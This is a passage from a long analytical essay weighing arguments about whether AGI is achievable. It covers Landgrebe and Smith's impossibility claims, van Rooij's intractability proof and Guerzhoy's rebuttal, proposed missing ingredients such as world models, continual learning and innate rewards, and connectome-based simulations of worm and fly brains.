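Landgrebe and Smith's argument is much stronger if an AGI has to reproduce what a brain does than if it only has to perform as well as people. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, makes this point against the first edition of their book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means getting the same results, from emulating it, which means getting them in the same way. Landgrebe and Smith require a software emulation of the human brain, but most AI researchers would be content with getting the same results. Human ability also varies a lot, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within that range.

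In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that the whole system is needed because psychoactive drugs impair the brain even though they disturb only part of its working. This is evidence that a brain needs its parts, but a different kind of machine might not need the same ones. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin making this point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

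The book warns that a machine with an inadequate model of language might respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or fail to understand a pun. Rapaport observes that people do both, and argues that imperfect models may be necessary. He cites Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that anyone who took everything into account would be too overwhelmed by complexity to act.

Landgrebe and Smith's best reply, from the book, is that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its errors grow exponentially. This happens with weather forecasts, where a small error in today's measurements can ruin a forecast for next month. But someone crossing a busy road looks, takes a few steps and looks again, so their errors don't have time to grow. A machine that keeps checking its surroundings can also manage with a model that is accurate for only a few seconds.

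Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this intelligence. This is the hardest fact for their argument, because it means that at least one physical system copes with a changing world, although everything it has learned comes from a past that differs from its future. Non-ergodicity alone therefore can't stop a machine from doing the same. Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something in the brain that no computer could have, and as materialists they can't appeal to a soul.

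Landgrebe and Smith can still say that evolution built the brain and that engineers can't copy it without a model. But engineers don't start with a model of the brain when they train a network. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as an implicit model and reject it too, on the grounds that no sample of past human behaviour could be adequate. People also have only a sample of the past to learn from, so this objection applies either to both networks and people or to neither.

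Rapaport also asks what kind of impossibility Landgrebe and Smith have established. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and his proof covers all programs that anyone will ever write. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They write in their book that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support their view that a large enough revolution in mathematics will not come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith still write only that they "do not think" the human mind can create such mathematics, with or without machine learning. They may be right, but they haven't proved this prediction about what mathematicians can achieve.

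Landgrebe and Smith end the paper with a more testable forecast. They predict that machines will fail if examiners keep renewing their tests with unseen material, because machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since a chatbot can summarise an email written this morning. They presumably mean material that is new in a deeper way. Testing can show whether machines can cope with that. Although Landgrebe and Smith distrust most benchmarks, they acknowledge that models still make measurable though more modest gains on tests designed to resist contamination.

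Rapaport compares their argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. People might go by rocket instead, he says, though they may still need the ladder to climb into the rocket. Similarly, a partial model that could never be an AGI by itself might become part of one, and building it would then be path progress. In 2023 Rapaport thought that statistical learning, the approach behind LLMs, would need to be combined with older methods, in which programmers write down common-sense knowledge and rules for reasoning.

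### Dr. Ingenia's problem

One can doubt that general intelligence can be learned without accepting Landgrebe and Smith's claims about models. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that learning will not produce it. The paper grants that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists, but the difficulty is finding it.

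They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program that fits in the available memory and behaves in a human-like way across situations.

Van Rooij and colleagues set a very low standard for success. If a quarter of the possible behaviours in some situation are ones a person might choose, a program that picks at random will choose a human-like behaviour 25 per cent of the time. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better, and the learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time. Both the margin over chance and the probability of finding the program may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power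 of the length.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. If the work grows as the square of the input's size, an input of 100 binary digits takes 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Trying every possible string of 100 binary digits would take about 10³⁰ steps, which is too many for any computer to finish in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that Ingenia's problem is intractable. They argue that Ingenia might succeed in trivially simple situations, but that the computation required would become astronomical in situations as complex as those people deal with.

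Their proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples of strings of zeros and ones, each labeled zero or one. Either a small, fast program predicts the label correctly every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than flipping a coin, and the solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, given a standard but unproved assumption, roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

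1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give this method the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that the method produces on fresh examples. Repeat the learning and testing many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that it doesn't.
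5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no fast method for Ingenia's problem exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind. They argue that such a system, which they call a "decoy", will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however human it appears. They also say that companies can't truthfully call AGI inevitable, because success is inevitable in practice only if there is a tractable way to achieve it.

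### The unspecified distribution

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof goes wrong at the second step. Ingenia needed a method that learns from examples of human behaviour. The strings and labels in the puzzle aren't human behaviour, so a method could learn well from people and fail on the puzzle. Such a method would create no contradiction, so the proof doesn't rule it out. The mistake is easy to miss because van Rooij and colleagues use the same letter, D, for both the distribution of human behaviour and an arbitrary distribution.

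The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. Computer scientists have known a similar result since the 1980s. But human behaviour is one particular distribution with a lot of structure. For instance, chess players follow the rules of chess, so a learner can rule out an enormous number of possibilities.

Guerzhoy confirms that something is wrong with the proof by applying it to other tasks. The mathematics stays the same if the task is recognising the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, instead of behaving like a human. The proof would then imply that learning this task is intractable, yet neural networks learned it in 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale is intractable, though this is trivial. Since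 the proof would equally rule out things machines have already learned, it can't show that they will never learn to behave like people.

Van Rooij's partial answer is that the proof covers only distributions that a fast procedure could generate, which include human behaviour if human thinking is itself tractable. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes far too little, because it also allows data from a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to run but practically impossible to work out from its outputs. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is equally hard to work out from examples.

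A defender of the proof could say that some of it is, because people can carry out a hash function with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples include the written steps, a machine may find the procedure easy to learn. If they leave the steps out, the task may be hopeless, but it is also unnatural, like predicting coded messages without ever seeing the key, which no person could do either. A person who wants to compute a hash follows the instructions instead of guessing the procedure from its results, so it is fair to let a machine do the same.

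Children also pose a difficulty for the proof's conclusion, because they learn to behave like people within twenty years from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution has prepared a child's brain for exactly this task. That is a good answer, but it means that a learner with suitable built-in tendencies, which engineers call inductive biases, can succeed where a blind search would take far too long. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to pictures, and Guerzhoy argues that any valid proof would have to allow for biases like these. He accepts that people may never find the right ones for AGI, and he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

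*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, still used the argument in 2026. It infers that existing AI systems can't realistically have people's general abilities because their makers created them in hours, months or years rather than eons. Even if Guerzhoy were wrong, this wouldn't follow from the theorem alone. Intractability describes how quickly the computation a problem requires grows as its inputs get longer, not the length at which it becomes infeasible. LLMs routinely produce replies that a person would write, and a random string of letters is almost never such a reply, so LLMs already beat chance by a wide margin in conversations that run to many pages. Van Rooij and colleagues would say that more rigorous tests reveal the differences from people, and such tests often do, but Ingenia's program only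 had to be slightly better than chance.

An AGI doesn't have to behave like a person. A machine that plays chess, writes contracts and learns new trades in ways no human would is still general. Van Rooij and colleagues also leave more room for partial success than they intend. They argue that engineers can't get around the theorem by learning each mental ability separately, because learning all the parts quickly and also assembling them quickly would give a fast solution to the whole. This rules out doing both, but it doesn't rule out learning every part and getting stuck on the assembly. The builders of an AGI could still use those parts if they ever found another way to put them together.

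## The view that a specific ingredient is still missing

Many sceptics accept that a computer could be generally intelligent and that LLMs are a real advance, but they say that today's systems still lack something necessary. Most of them name a specific missing ingredient, though they disagree about what it is.

The claim that an ingredient is missing can mean that today's systems don't have it, that nobody could supply it by extending those systems (for example, by making them larger or giving them tools), or that nobody knows what it is. These claims are independent. A baker who forgets the eggs can't add them to the finished cake, but knows what is missing and can reuse nearly all of the recipe. A guest who has never baked may taste the same cake and have no idea what went wrong. Showing that LLMs lack an ingredient is therefore not enough to show that they are a dead end.

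The best-known proposals for the missing ingredient come from people with different backgrounds. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. LeCun won it for work on neural networks, and Sutton for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and Erik Larson is a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, runs the research organisation Convergent Research. Steven Byrnes is a physicist who became an AI safety researcher.

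| Ingredient | Who proposes it | What today's systems lack | What would show its presence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | LeCun | Predictions of what an action will do in the physical world | A robot that plans and does unfamiliar household jobs | LeCun has funding to build one and says no such robot exists |
| Continual learning | Sutton | Lasting change from experience after release | An assistant that gets better at one person's job for months without losing other skills | Notes and occasional retraining are partial substitutes |
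| Symbolic reasoning | Marcus | Rules that hold for any value of a variable | Equal success on a problem after someone changes its names and numbers | LLMs can use programs that follow exact rules |
| Inference to the best explanation | Larson | A way to guess what explains a surprising fact | Good explanations of facts unlike anything in the training data | No agreed test |
| Data efficiency | Marblestone and many others | The ability to learn a lot from a little | Adult language from as many words as a child hears | Training takes thousands of times more |
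| Innate rewards | Marblestone, Byrnes | The many built-in signals that guide a brain's learning | Faster learning in a network that has such signals | Some support from animals, little from machines |

### Predicting what will happen

A world model predicts how a situation will change if someone takes a particular action. A person carrying a full cup of coffee toward a swing door can foresee the door knocking the cup, and so backs through it. LeCun wants machines to plan like this. Brown University (2026) reports that he considers LLMs essentially a dead end, and that he expects world models to learn from video, sound and other noisy data rather than large amounts of text. SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026) gives his reason, which is that systems based on language lack a structured understanding of the physical world.

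LeCun told a technology conference that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as video from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He thinks this is why there are still no household robots or level-five cars, meaning cars that can drive anywhere without human help.

In a September 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the opposite view, arguing that a network can't predict trillions of words of internet text without building a model of the world. Sutton replied that LLMs can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.

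Predicting what a person will write and predicting what will happen aren't as separate as Sutton suggests. Suppose a lab report says that a student dropped a ball from 20 metres, and the next words give the time it took to land. A network that predicts "two seconds" has predicted both what the person wrote and what the ball did. LeCun has a stronger case with things that people rarely write down, such as how a wet towel behaves when someone lifts it by one corner.

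The lack of such robots is also weaker evidence than it seems. An AGI has to do intellectual tasks, and a paralysed person who can't clear a table doesn't lack general intelligence. Robots may fail because their hands are clumsy, or because nobody can make them reliable enough to sell. LeCun must also assume that intellectual work depends on an understanding of the physical world that can't be learned from text. This is plausible for an engineer judging whether a bracket will hold, but much less so for a tax lawyer.

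LeCun claims to know what is missing and is trying to build it. According to Smith (2025), his company, AMI Labs, is working on systems that understand physics and keep a persistent memory. It has raised over $1 billion, but investors have put far more into LLMs, as LeCun complains, so funding is weak evidence of who is right. Gamble, whose firm invests in AMI Labs, reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun thinks today's models are useful but answers "Absolutely no" when asked whether they will reach human-level intelligence.

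Sutton partly agrees with LeCun about what is missing. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that no AI program learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, because it learned its own model of each game it played and used the model to plan. But its designers trained it separately for each game, and it never had to plan anything like a trip to another city, which involves both large and small steps. So the ingredient exists in a limited form, and the difficulty is making it general.

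### Learning after release

An LLM's weights, the strengths of its connections, usually stop changing when its makers release it. Sutton finds it absurd to say that a system that no longer learns has PhD-level expertise.

Sutton thinks of intelligence as working on a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and changing the actions to increase the rewards. The reward may be years away, as it is for someone founding a company. His method, temporal-difference learning, handles this by continually estimating how well things will turn out. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimate of its chance of winning rises, and that rise reinforces the capture before the game ends.

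Sutton told Patel that nothing in a conversation shows an LLM whether its answer was right, that it has no goal that would make one answer better than another, and that an unexpected reply doesn't change it. Patel answered that reinforcement learning already gives LLMs goals. Companies reward them for solving mathematics problems, and some have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said imitating human text is a good start because a model that sometimes gets the right answer can then learn from its successes. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a machine can calculate the consequences of a step in a proof but has to discover the consequences of an action in the world.

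Sutton's complaint about goals no longer fits the way companies train LLMs, at least where a program can check the answers. His complaint about learning after release has held up better. Khurram Javed, a former student who co-founded Oak Lab with him, told Sequoia Capital that they don't object to extensive training beforehand. They disagree with the rest of the field about letting the model learn afterwards.

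They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any single mind because it contains many other minds. Nobody can therefore teach a machine everything in advance. New employees, for example, become useful by learning what their particular clients like and how their office works. Javed also mentions people who, after decades, lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet.

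If engineers simply keep training the model, they run into catastrophic forgetting. Adjusting the whole network to fit one new example damages what it had already learned, because the same weights contribute to many abilities. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) notes that the same networks that forget one task while learning another can usually do both if they train on both together, so a lack of capacity is not the main cause.

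Some companies work around the problem by updating in batches. Cursor, which makes programming tools, collects data from many users and then updates its model once. Javed counts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others.

Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable". His cure has two parts. Each weight gets its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it, so most weights barely change when the network sees something new. The network also keeps receiving new units with random weights, and training strengthens those that prove useful. Sutton and colleagues published a version of the second part, called continual backprop, in *Nature*. But Sutton has a company to promote, and he hasn't yet shown that the cure works in anything the size of an LLM. He still has to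 combine the two parts, which he hopes to do over the next couple of years.

Javed doesn't think engineers can apply the new algorithms to an existing model, because a model has to learn how to learn from the start of training. But he thinks engineers could use them to train a new foundation model. So Sutton and Javed hold that LLMs lack continual learning and that nobody can add it to a finished LLM, but they deny that it is a mystery. If they're right, much of what engineers know about training LLMs would still be useful.

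### Notes in place of learning

LLM products already have substitutes for continual learning. A model can write notes about a user or a project and read them later in its context, the text it uses when it replies. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on the interview, points out that a system can learn continually even if the LLM inside it doesn't.

Byrnes doubts that notes are enough for continual learning. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he makes what he calls a narrow point, that people's brains change as they learn, so a network that only imitates people would have to reproduce the results of all that change with fixed weights. He warns readers not to infer from the post that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence, though he says in a separate essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, that he doesn't expect them to.

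In the comments on the post on imitation, Byrnes proposed training an LLM on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking it hard questions the books don't answer. He predicts the model would fail.

His reason is that an LLM has only a fixed number of layers, each building on the ones before, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks this chain of new ideas is too long for the layers. Since the weights haven't changed, the textbook remains just as unintelligible to the model at every token, whereas a human student finds after a few weeks that the same sentences make sense.

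One commenter replied that the model can get around the limit by writing. It can work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation that suits it, and build the next idea on that explanation. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations that turn out to help. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just another textbook page, and that no page could teach eigenvectors in a single pass. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and would probably fail the test.

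*Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* includes a comparison that supports Byrnes. One contributor says that relying on stored notes is like giving a middle-school pupil the raw lab notebooks of a million graduate students and expecting the pupil to become a great scientist. But the same contributor says it would help to turn the notes into papers, then reviews, then textbooks and problem sets. LLMs can write textbooks and problem sets, and engineers can train the next model on them.

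Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so Byrnes relies on indirect evidence. He observes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests to him that LLMs get their real understanding from training and little from context. This is weak evidence, because companies would buy the data even if models learned quite well from context, as long as training worked better. His observation that LLMs do worse on strange private software, full of connections that appear nowhere on the internet, is stronger evidence.

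Another commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026. It uses a second network to turn a document into a small set of extra weights for the LLM. These weights approximate the result of thousands of steps of ordinary training. Byrnes called it a cool idea but not real continual learning. That may be right, but Doc-to-LoRA counts against the simpler claim that an LLM can't quickly turn what it has just read into changes in its weights.

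People also disagree about whether the obstacle is scientific. Javed calls it "absolutely an algorithmic gap". A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, suspects that it is mostly a matter of cost. A company that let its own copy of a model learn on the job would have to start again whenever a better model came out, and new ones come out every few months. Both explanations may be true. Either would account for the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing long-term memories, so the score doesn't help decide between them.

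### A child's words and a model's tokens

Patel opened another interview, *Adam Marblestone*, released in December 2025, by asking how the brain learns so much from so little. Marblestone called this the "quadrillion-dollar question" and said he didn't know the answer.

By a rough calculation, a competitive LLM is trained on around 170,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 18. If a child hears 20,000 words a day, that comes to about 130 million words over 18 years (20,000 × 365 × 18). TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, a summary of a conversation with LeCun, puts the training data of a competitive LLM at 30 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, this is 22.5 trillion words, which would take the child about three million years to hear.

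The figure of 20,000 words is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Someone who listened to nonstop speech for 16 hours a day, at 150 words a minute, would still hear fewer than a billion words by age 18. The model's training data would be more than 20,000 times larger.

However, children also learn by seeing. The 30 trillion tokens take up about 10¹⁴ bytes. If a child's eyes send the brain two million bytes a second for 12 hours a day, the child receives that much in a little over three years. LeCun sees this as a reason to train machines on video. But blind children learn to speak and reason well, so the extra visual data can't be the whole explanation.

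The comparison is also unfair to LLMs because no 18-year-old knows as much law, medicine and Portuguese as an LLM does. LLMs can also often learn an invented word or an unfamiliar format from a few examples in a prompt. It may be fairer to compare an LLM's training with evolution and childhood combined, and its learning from a prompt with an adult's learning. Even on that comparison, though, adults are better at retaining what they learn.

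It isn't obvious how efficiently an AGI would have to learn. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about a machine that learns on the job but needs 100 times as much repetition as a person. One thought such a machine would cause an upheaval long before it caught up with people. Another thought it would be unworkable, since someone would have to show it a task 500 or 1,000 times instead of five or ten.

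How much it matters that a machine needs many examples depends on whether copies can share what they learn. If one machine needs 1,000 demonstrations and its makers then copy it a million times, the training effort per copy is tiny, and Sutton expects this kind of copying to bring huge savings. Copying doesn't help when few examples exist, as with a disease that only 40 people have ever had or the preferences of a single client.

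Poor data efficiency is better understood as a symptom than as the missing ingredient itself, because the fact that LLMs need too much data doesn't explain what would let them manage with less.

### Rewards that evolved

Marblestone guesses that the difference lies in what the brain trains itself to do. Engineers train a neural network against a loss function, a formula that scores its errors. They prefer simple ones, such as a measure of how badly the network predicted the next token. Marblestone suspects that the brain evolved many loss functions, which form a kind of curriculum by teaching different areas different things at different ages.

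Byrnes has a more detailed theory, which Marblestone explains in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. The theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing very little, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and produces both reflexes and the rewards that train the rest of the brain.

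This raises a problem, because people feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a famous scientist, and no gene can specify what a famous scientist is. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone explained how this works using Patel's example of a spider. An innate visual system detects something small and dark moving quickly toward the body and triggers a flinch. A Thought Assessor then learns which activity elsewhere in the brain tends to come just before a flinch. Some of that activity represents the learned concept of a spider, so eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger the innate reaction.

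Some evidence supports parts of the theory. In a 2023 study of mice, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect complicated innate machinery. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different teaching signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song of an older tutor, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate.

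These findings support the idea that animals have many specialised rewards, but they don't show that a machine needs them to be generally intelligent. Many of the innate signals biologists have identified concern loneliness, mating or play, and may do more to explain what animals want than how they learn so fast. A more direct test would be to give a network a richer set of loss functions and see whether it needs much less data.

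LLM training also has something loosely similar to a Thought Assessor. Companies often train a network to predict how people will rate an answer, then use its predictions as rewards for the LLM. However, LLM training uses few such predictors and introduces them late.

Marblestone calls his view a hunch and says that nobody knows which loss functions the cortex uses. He also accepts in his essay that if large LLMs already have enough stored knowledge and sophistication, AI researchers will learn little from Byrnes's model. Supporters of this proposed ingredient admit more readily than supporters of the others that the details are unknown.

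### Rules and explanations

Marcus has been making his case since well before LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed a simple network trained to repeat whatever number it receives. It is trained only on even numbers written in binary, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, which ends in 1, it still puts 0 at the end. A person would see the rule that the output always matches the input. Marcus thinks that intelligence requires rules of this kind, with variables that can stand for anything, and that AI will have to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols.

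Engineers now routinely combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. An LLM can write and run a computer program that applies its rules exactly to any number. LLMs can also work with Lean, a system that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Marcus could fairly say that this confirms his advice to combine the two approaches. But it also means that the whole system now has the missing ingredient, even if the network lacks it, and that people supplied it by extending LLMs.

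Sutton would draw a different lesson, since he told Patel that general methods such as search and learning have "totally won" against methods that build in human knowledge. LeCun and Sutton both want to build machines that learn a world model from experience and plan with it, and Byrnes predicts that AGI will work this way. But some of the proposed missing ingredients come from rival theories. At least on symbols, either Marcus or Sutton is probably wrong about what an AGI needs.

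Larson's candidate for the missing ingredient is closer to Deutsch's creation of explanations. It is the kind of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. For example, a woman who comes home to a broken window and a cricket ball on the carpet concludes that children have been playing outside. She can't deduce this, because a burglar might have left the ball there, and she can't reach it by counting similar cases, because she may never have come across one. Larson argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that nobody knows how to program abduction, and that better deduction or more data won't produce it.

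Any chatbot will suggest that children broke the window, but Larson can reply that its training data contain plenty of stories about balls and windows. To settle the matter, a chatbot would have to explain surprising facts that have no close precedent, using an explanation nobody had yet published. Javed says that the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them is "totally missing" from current systems, and Byrnes wrote in 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs hadn't produced useful new concepts. The AI-assisted breakthroughs that Quanta Magazine mentions make this view harder to defend, although a new proof doesn't always need a new concept.

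The weakest part of Larson's case is his inference that, because nobody knows how to program abduction, data won't produce it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody anticipated how skilfully neural networks would use language, an area where symbolic methods had always persisted. People didn't know how to program fluent conversation, but they achieved it by training a network, though abduction may turn out differently.

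### Whether a missing part means no progress

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers the objection that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would already have found it. He concedes that valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives a few counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that AI companies are content to scale up what they have, but would all start looking for something new at once if scaling stopped working.

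Believing that something is missing doesn't commit anyone to thinking that AGI is far away. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two, but in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he thinks businesses have been slow to adopt AI because the models lack necessary capabilities, not because new technology always spreads slowly. He quotes Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, so a real AGI would too. The comparison is slightly flawed, because contracts, interviews and laws are already designed for human workers.

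There can be progress even if an ingredient is missing. Sutton calls LLMs an "amazing scientific breakthrough" and puts fluent use of language at perhaps 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence. The percentage is a guess, but it suggests that he sees some progress. He denies that researchers should build the rest on top of LLMs. He grants that nothing in principle stops them from starting with human knowledge and adding experience later, but says that in practice this has always turned out badly because people become attached to the knowledge they put in.

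Go is a more mixed example than Sutton suggests. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing itself. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and was stronger, which fits Sutton's argument. But AlphaZero kept AlphaGo's basic design, a neural network that guides a search through possible moves, and many of the same people built it. AlphaGo was therefore a step toward AlphaZero, even though the human games turned out to be unnecessary. LLMs could likewise be a step toward a later system that stops imitating human text but keeps the networks, chips and training methods.

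## What brain maps and brain simulations have shown

One argument for progress toward AGI rests on neuroscience rather than on LLMs. Intelligence comes from a physical organ, the brain, which neuroscientists are mapping in increasing detail. Their maps show how it works, and once people understand how a process works, they can write a program that carries it out. So each better map brings computers closer to doing what brains do.

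Few sceptics deny that intelligence has a physical basis, and even Landgrebe and Smith accept this. It is less certain that a map of a brain shows how the brain works, or that anyone could write a program based on what they learned from the map.

Engineers could use a brain map to copy a brain, as someone might copy a clock gear by gear without knowing what each gear is for. Alternatively, scientists could use the map to learn some principle of intelligence, which engineers could then build into a machine that is nothing like a brain. Copying a brain requires far more detail than learning a principle from it, but far less understanding.

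### How researchers make a connectome

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which works only on a dead brain. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals and cut it into slices, often more than a thousand times thinner than a human hair. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope, which can show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software then lines up the photographs and traces each neuron from slice to slice. The software makes mistakes, such as running two neurons together, so people proofread the result. This proofreading is still a bottleneck, especially for mammals, whose neurons are large and have complicated shapes.

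Better microscopes and software have made brain mapping much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, of a worm, cost about $16,500 per neuron after adjusting for inflation, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. The tracing software is a form of AI, so AI is helping people map brains, even if the maps never contribute to AI development.

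Electron microscope images show the shapes of neurons but give few clues to their chemistry, such as which signalling chemical a neuron releases or which receptors the neuron on the other side has. The chemical and receptors determine how strong a connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. A map may therefore show that two neurons connect without showing which of these effects one has on the other.

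### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs.

Attempts to simulate this worm suggest that a connectome is not enough to copy a nervous system. The worm's map is 40 years old, and an ordinary home computer can easily simulate 300 neurons. Yet when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the attempts in 2025, no simulation came close to the real worm's range of behaviour, which includes following smells to food, learning to avoid chemicals it associates with harm, and sleeping.

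OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has simulated a worm that can crawl, but its simulated neurons sent signals to the body and received none back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds feedback from the body to the neurons. It has 136 simulated neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags toward the source of a chemical. Its makers checked their model neurons against electrical recordings for only five neurons, and worked out the settings for the others by grouping similar neurons. They then adjusted the connections until the simulated activity resembled activity in real worms. They knew from the connectome which neurons to connect, but had to get nearly everything else from other measurements or by fitting.

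Researchers simulating the worm were short of data about how its neurons affect one another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time with a pulse of light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, or about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head. They then stimulated the same neurons in a computer model based on the connectome and compared the results.

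A neuron was more likely to respond if it had a direct connection to the stimulated neuron, and responses tended to be stronger in pairs for which the model predicted a large response. But Randi and colleagues found that, overall, the model's predictions of response strength were worse than guessing the average response every time (R² was below 0). The agreement was still poor when they chose the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements as well as possible.

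One reason is that neurons also communicate outside their wired connections, by releasing molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid, and even an accurate wiring map doesn't show these signals. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. In mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally, three kinds of neuron that had responded strongly to RID responded weakly or not at all.

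This is strong evidence that a wiring map alone doesn't show how the worm's nervous system works, but weaker evidence that the same is true of people. Randi and colleagues suggest that signaling by drifting molecules may suit the worm because it is so small, and may be slower or weaker in larger brains. The engineered worms were also sluggish, and some of the model's errors may come from its other assumptions.

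The atlas's measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. So people can measure at least some of what the wiring leaves out and check simulations against those measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, models only a core set of the worm's neurons, but it includes a map like the atlas, made by stimulating each simulated neuron in turn.

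A copy of a brain probably doesn't have to be exact. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, yet both behave like worms. But the map doesn't show which connections matter.

### The fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and then fly researchers, teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers around the world corrected its mistakes.

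In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used this connectome to simulate the whole brain. Their model neurons are very simple. Incoming signals push a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back toward its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets how strongly one affects the other. Software predicts which chemical each neuron releases, and this determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. The researchers could freely choose only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

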